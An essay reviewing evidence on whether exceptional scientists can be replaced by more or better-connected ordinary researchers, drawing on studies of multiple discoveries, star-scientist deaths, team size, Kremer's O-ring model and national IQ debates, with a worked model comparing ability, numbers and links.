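Different people have often made the same discovery independently, which suggests that exceptional people are not irreplaceable. *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business* (Muthukrishna, 2026) gives two famous examples. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection in 1858, before Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species*. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had studied, of which 179 involved two discoverers and two involved nine.

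These cases are strong evidence that knowledge already in circulation makes some discoveries almost inevitable, but weaker evidence that ordinary people can make them. Leibniz, who could have replaced Newton, was one of the most able people of his century. David Hilbert came nearest to duplicating general relativity, working on the final equations at the same time as Einstein in November 1915. Hilbert was among the world's leading mathematicians, and Einstein had explained his ideas to him that summer. A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out the discoveries that only one person made.

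Merton thought his evidence was compatible with the existence of genius. In 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses, he found at least 32 discoveries that other scientists had also made. It took 30 other people, several of them eminent, to duplicate those discoveries. In his view, a genius is someone whose work would otherwise take many scientists to do. If he is right, many scientists can replace one genius, but they have to be very good themselves, and the discoveries may take longer.

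### What happens when a star scientist dies

Sudden deaths come closer to an experiment because they remove an exceptional person at a time unrelated to how the work was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the surviving collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. It compared them with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

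Each star had worked with 47 of these colleagues on average. If the colleagues were equally productive, their lost output equaled the work of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The fall was steeper for people who worked on topics close to the star's, but no steeper for collaborators of stars with good connections to the main funding agency. Azoulay and colleagues therefore concluded that the collaborators had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas", not just help with grants.

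Other researchers in the field, however, published more on a star's topics after the star died. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 narrow research topics on which 452 stars had been working when they died with 31,142 similar topics whose stars survived, excluding the stars' own papers. Former collaborators' output on a topic fell by 20.7 per cent after the death, while everyone else's rose by 8.6 per cent. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, total output on the topic did not fall and may have risen slightly. Within five years, the increase from non-collaborators had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

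Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field.

Both results can be true, since a star gives close colleagues ideas they cannot get elsewhere and also discourages other people from trying different ones. But neither study shows that ordinary scientists can do what a star did. The newcomers may have been exceptional themselves, and nobody knows whether they found what the star would have found. The 2019 study also warns against applying its results to fields such as pure mathematics, where very small teams are common.

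#### The later careers of young mathematicians

Stars owe their status partly to past success, which may reflect luck and funding. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) used an earlier measure of talent, teenagers' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad. They followed about 4,700 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point on the 42-point scale was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical papers and 4.5 per cent more citations later in life. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments.

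Competitors from low-income countries, however, earned 56 per cent fewer citations than equally successful ones from rich countries. At 4.5 per cent a point, that gap is equivalent to about 19 points in the competition. Even within this select group, talent and access to universities and colleagues both varied greatly, and their effects were of similar size.

### What team size can show

If ordinary researchers could replace exceptional ones, science should have sped up greatly as the number of scientists grew. Yudkowsky sees little sign of this. His impression is that the world changed about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, when there were far more scientists. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Another,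 who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replies that the easy experiments had already been done. The first prize-winning work needed little more than a graphene flake with a few wires attached, while later experiments stacked several pristine sheets in exact positions. If problems get harder, output per scientist will fall whether or not new scientists are as good as the old ones.

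Scientists increasingly work in teams. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In the 1950s, the most cited papers were more likely to come from people working alone, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

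Teams produce most of the outstanding work, but this doesn't show that they can replace outstanding people, because a team may include one. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of people working. By 2000, team papers earned 2.1 times as many citations as solo papers, but the average team had more than three members, so team papers earned fewer citations per author.

#### Do small teams make the more original discoveries?

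Work can also attract citations by extending a popular idea. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate such work from work that changes direction. Across more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software, they found that each additional team member was associated with less disruption. They added that topic and research design surely explained part of the difference.

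They relied on the disruption index,

$$DI = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

$N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of the earlier studies it cites, $N_B$ is the number that cite both, and $N_R$ is the number that cite only the earlier studies. If these numbers are 60, 40 and 100, the index is 0.10. Had the paper cited more of the relevant earlier studies, 20 of the 60 might have counted toward $N_B$ instead, and another 200 papers might have been added to $N_R$. The index would then be −0.05 for the same discovery.

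Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams appear more disruptive largely because larger teams cite more references. Using about 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, and disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a version of the disruption index that considers one reference at a time, which better identified Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs. Larger teams were more disruptive on that measure too.

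Wu had already defended the original result against an earlier challenge. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, adjusted statistically for the number of references and reproduced a rival finding that larger teams were more disruptive over five years. Over ten years or more, however, small teams were again more disruptive. They think small teams' work takes longer to be recognized. But Huang and Xie's reversal held at every period from two years to thirty, so slow recognition cannot explain it. The two groups differ mainly in how they correct for references. Huang and Xie delete references at random, which changes which earlier studies count as well as how many, so their result is not decisive either. Still, it now looks doubtful that small teams are especially original.

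None of this work measures ability. A pair of brilliant people and a pair of average people both count as a team of two.

### Why a good colleague can be worth more in a good group

So far numbers and quality have appeared as substitutes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a kind of work in which they support each other. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Leaving out the cost of equipment, a team of $n$ workers who each perform one task produces on average

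$$y = nB\,q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n,$$

where $B$ is the value per worker of flawless work and $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives worker $i$'s part.

Suppose ten people work together and nine of them have a reliability of 95 per cent. Raising the tenth from 95 to 99 per cent saves another 2.5 per cent of the product's maximum value. If the other nine were at 80 per cent, the same improvement would save about 0.5 per cent, so the enhancement is worth nearly five times as much in the better group. Raising all ten from 95 to 99 per cent would have a larger effect, increasing output by about half.

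The model also predicts that able people will work with each other. If two workers are at 90 per cent and two are at 50 per cent, pairing like with like gives $0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06$, while mixed pairs give $0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90$.

The opposite is true when a group needs only one member to find an answer that everyone can check. Improving one person is then worth less if the others are already good. Research includes both kinds of work, but one large study suggests that it is more like Kremer's. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones examined 24 million articles and found that a team's citations depended more on its less cited members than on its most cited one. A team's citations were typically close to the harmonic mean of what its members achieved individually. For two people whose papers usually earn 10 and 100 citations, that is about 18, compared with an ordinary average of 55. Some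 of this pattern may reflect the choice of projects, since a famous scientist may spend less time on a paper with a junior colleague. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that researchers tend to team up with people of similar standing.

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one reliable worker with several unreliable ones. This is true of the manual work of surgery, but not of tasks where people can compare answers and outvote each other's independent mistakes.

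### Does a nation's average matter more than a person's own score?

The economist Garett Jones applies similar reasoning to whole countries in *Hive Mind* (2015). He estimates that a person whose test score is two standard deviations higher earns about 30 per cent more, while a country whose average score is two standard deviations higher has average pay about eight times as high. He infers that most of the benefit of a person's ability goes to other people. In his view, people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and choose better policies, which makes everyone around them more productive.

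Jones uses Kremer's model to help explain why a person's own score has so little effect on their pay. He supposes that every economy has "foolproof" jobs as well as delicate O-ring work. In foolproof jobs, a few less skilled workers can do as much as one skilled worker, so someone slightly less able than their neighbours can take such a job for nearly the same pay. But a country in which almost nobody is highly reliable cannot do the delicate work at all.

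If Jones is right, modestly enhancing everybody would bring far more than the sum of the private gains. But much of the original data is poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published average IQs for 185 countries in 2002, although they had test results for only 81 and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the evidence systematically in 2010 and arrived at about 82. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jones answers that international school tests show a similar pattern. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, for example, linked pupils' scores in mathematics and science to economic growth in 50 countries.

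Better tests do not show whether higher scores make countries richer or the reverse. Rich countries can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which raise scores. Average scores rose far too fast during the twentieth century for genes to explain the increase. Ports, honest courts or a history of peace could also raise both income and scores.

Studies of migrants help separate the effect of a person's own ability from the effect of the ability of those around them. Jones and Joel Schneider found in 2010 that each extra IQ point in an immigrant group's home country was associated with about 1 per cent higher pay in the United States, much as it is for individuals. They calculated that this direct effect explains only about one-sixth of income inequality between countries. Michael Clemens and colleagues compared workers from 42 countries and found that people can often earn several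 times as much in the United States as similar people do at home. Jones would expect this, because migrants gain more able colleagues. But they also gain better machines, roads and laws, and the comparison does not separate these benefits from the effect of colleagues. Spillovers from ability are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are nearly as large as Jones believes.

### Ability, numbers or links: a worked comparison

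A group could make everyone more able, recruit more members, or improve its links. Suppose it has a job that would take one person 1,000 hours, of which a share $p$ is divisible. There are $n$ members, each works $a$ times as fast as an ordinary person, and each spends $h$ hours with every colleague. Adding ability to Amdahl's law and the cost of meetings gives a time of

$$T = \frac{1000}{a}\left(1-p+\frac{p}{n}\right) + h(n-1).$$

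At the start, $a = 1$ and $h = 2$. The table compares making everyone 20 per cent faster at the work itself, doubling the membership, and halving the time meetings take.

| Members | Divisible share | No change | Faster members | Twice as many | Better links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 118 h | 101 h | **88 h** | 109 h |
| 10 | 90% | 208 h | **176 h** | 183 h | 199 h |
| 10 | 50% | 568 h | **476 h** | 563 h | 559 h |
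| 40 | 100% | 103 h | 99 h | 171 h | **64 h** |
| 40 | 90% | 201 h | 180 h | 269 h | **162 h** |
| 40 | 50% | 591 h | **505 h** | 664 h | 552 h |

Recruiting helps most when a small group has a job that can be fully divided. In the larger group, people already spend 78 hours in meetings, so better links help most unless much of the job must be done in sequence. In that case, greater ability helps most in groups of both sizes, because it is the only change that shortens the sequential part. The sizes of the three changes are arbitrary, and the comparison leaves out their costs, so the change that helps most could still be a bad investment.

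A problem that depends on one insight needs a different calculation, because working faster does not help people who could never have that insight. Suppose only someone with an IQ of at least 175 can have it. On a normal curve that is about one person in 3.5 million, so a population of one million has a 25 per cent chance of including such a person, however well its members are linked. Doubling the population raises the chance to 44 per cent. Raising everyone's IQ by 7.3 points, the estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos, raises it to 96 per cent. Population growth alone would have to be about elevenfold to achieve the same chance.

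Assuming a sharp cut-off favours raising ability over adding people. More realistically, less able people might also have the idea, but less often. If the chance doubled with every 15 points of IQ, raising everyone by 7.3 points would multiply a small chance of success by 1.4, so doubling the population would be better. If the chance rose tenfold with every 15 points, the same enhancement would triple it. The two options are equal when the chance rises about fourfold with every 15 points. Nobody has measured how steeply it rises for deep problems. The Olympiad results suggest that the rise is fairly gentle for ordinary papers and much steeper for work that wins a Fields Medal.

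Links can still matter for a problem of this kind. If the idea combines facts that different people know, nobody may be able to think of it until those people are in contact. Links also determine how many of the million people can work on the problem. The careers of Olympiad competitors from poorer countries suggest that some people with the necessary ability may live where no university will find them. Bringing them in would raise the chance of success without enhancing anyone.
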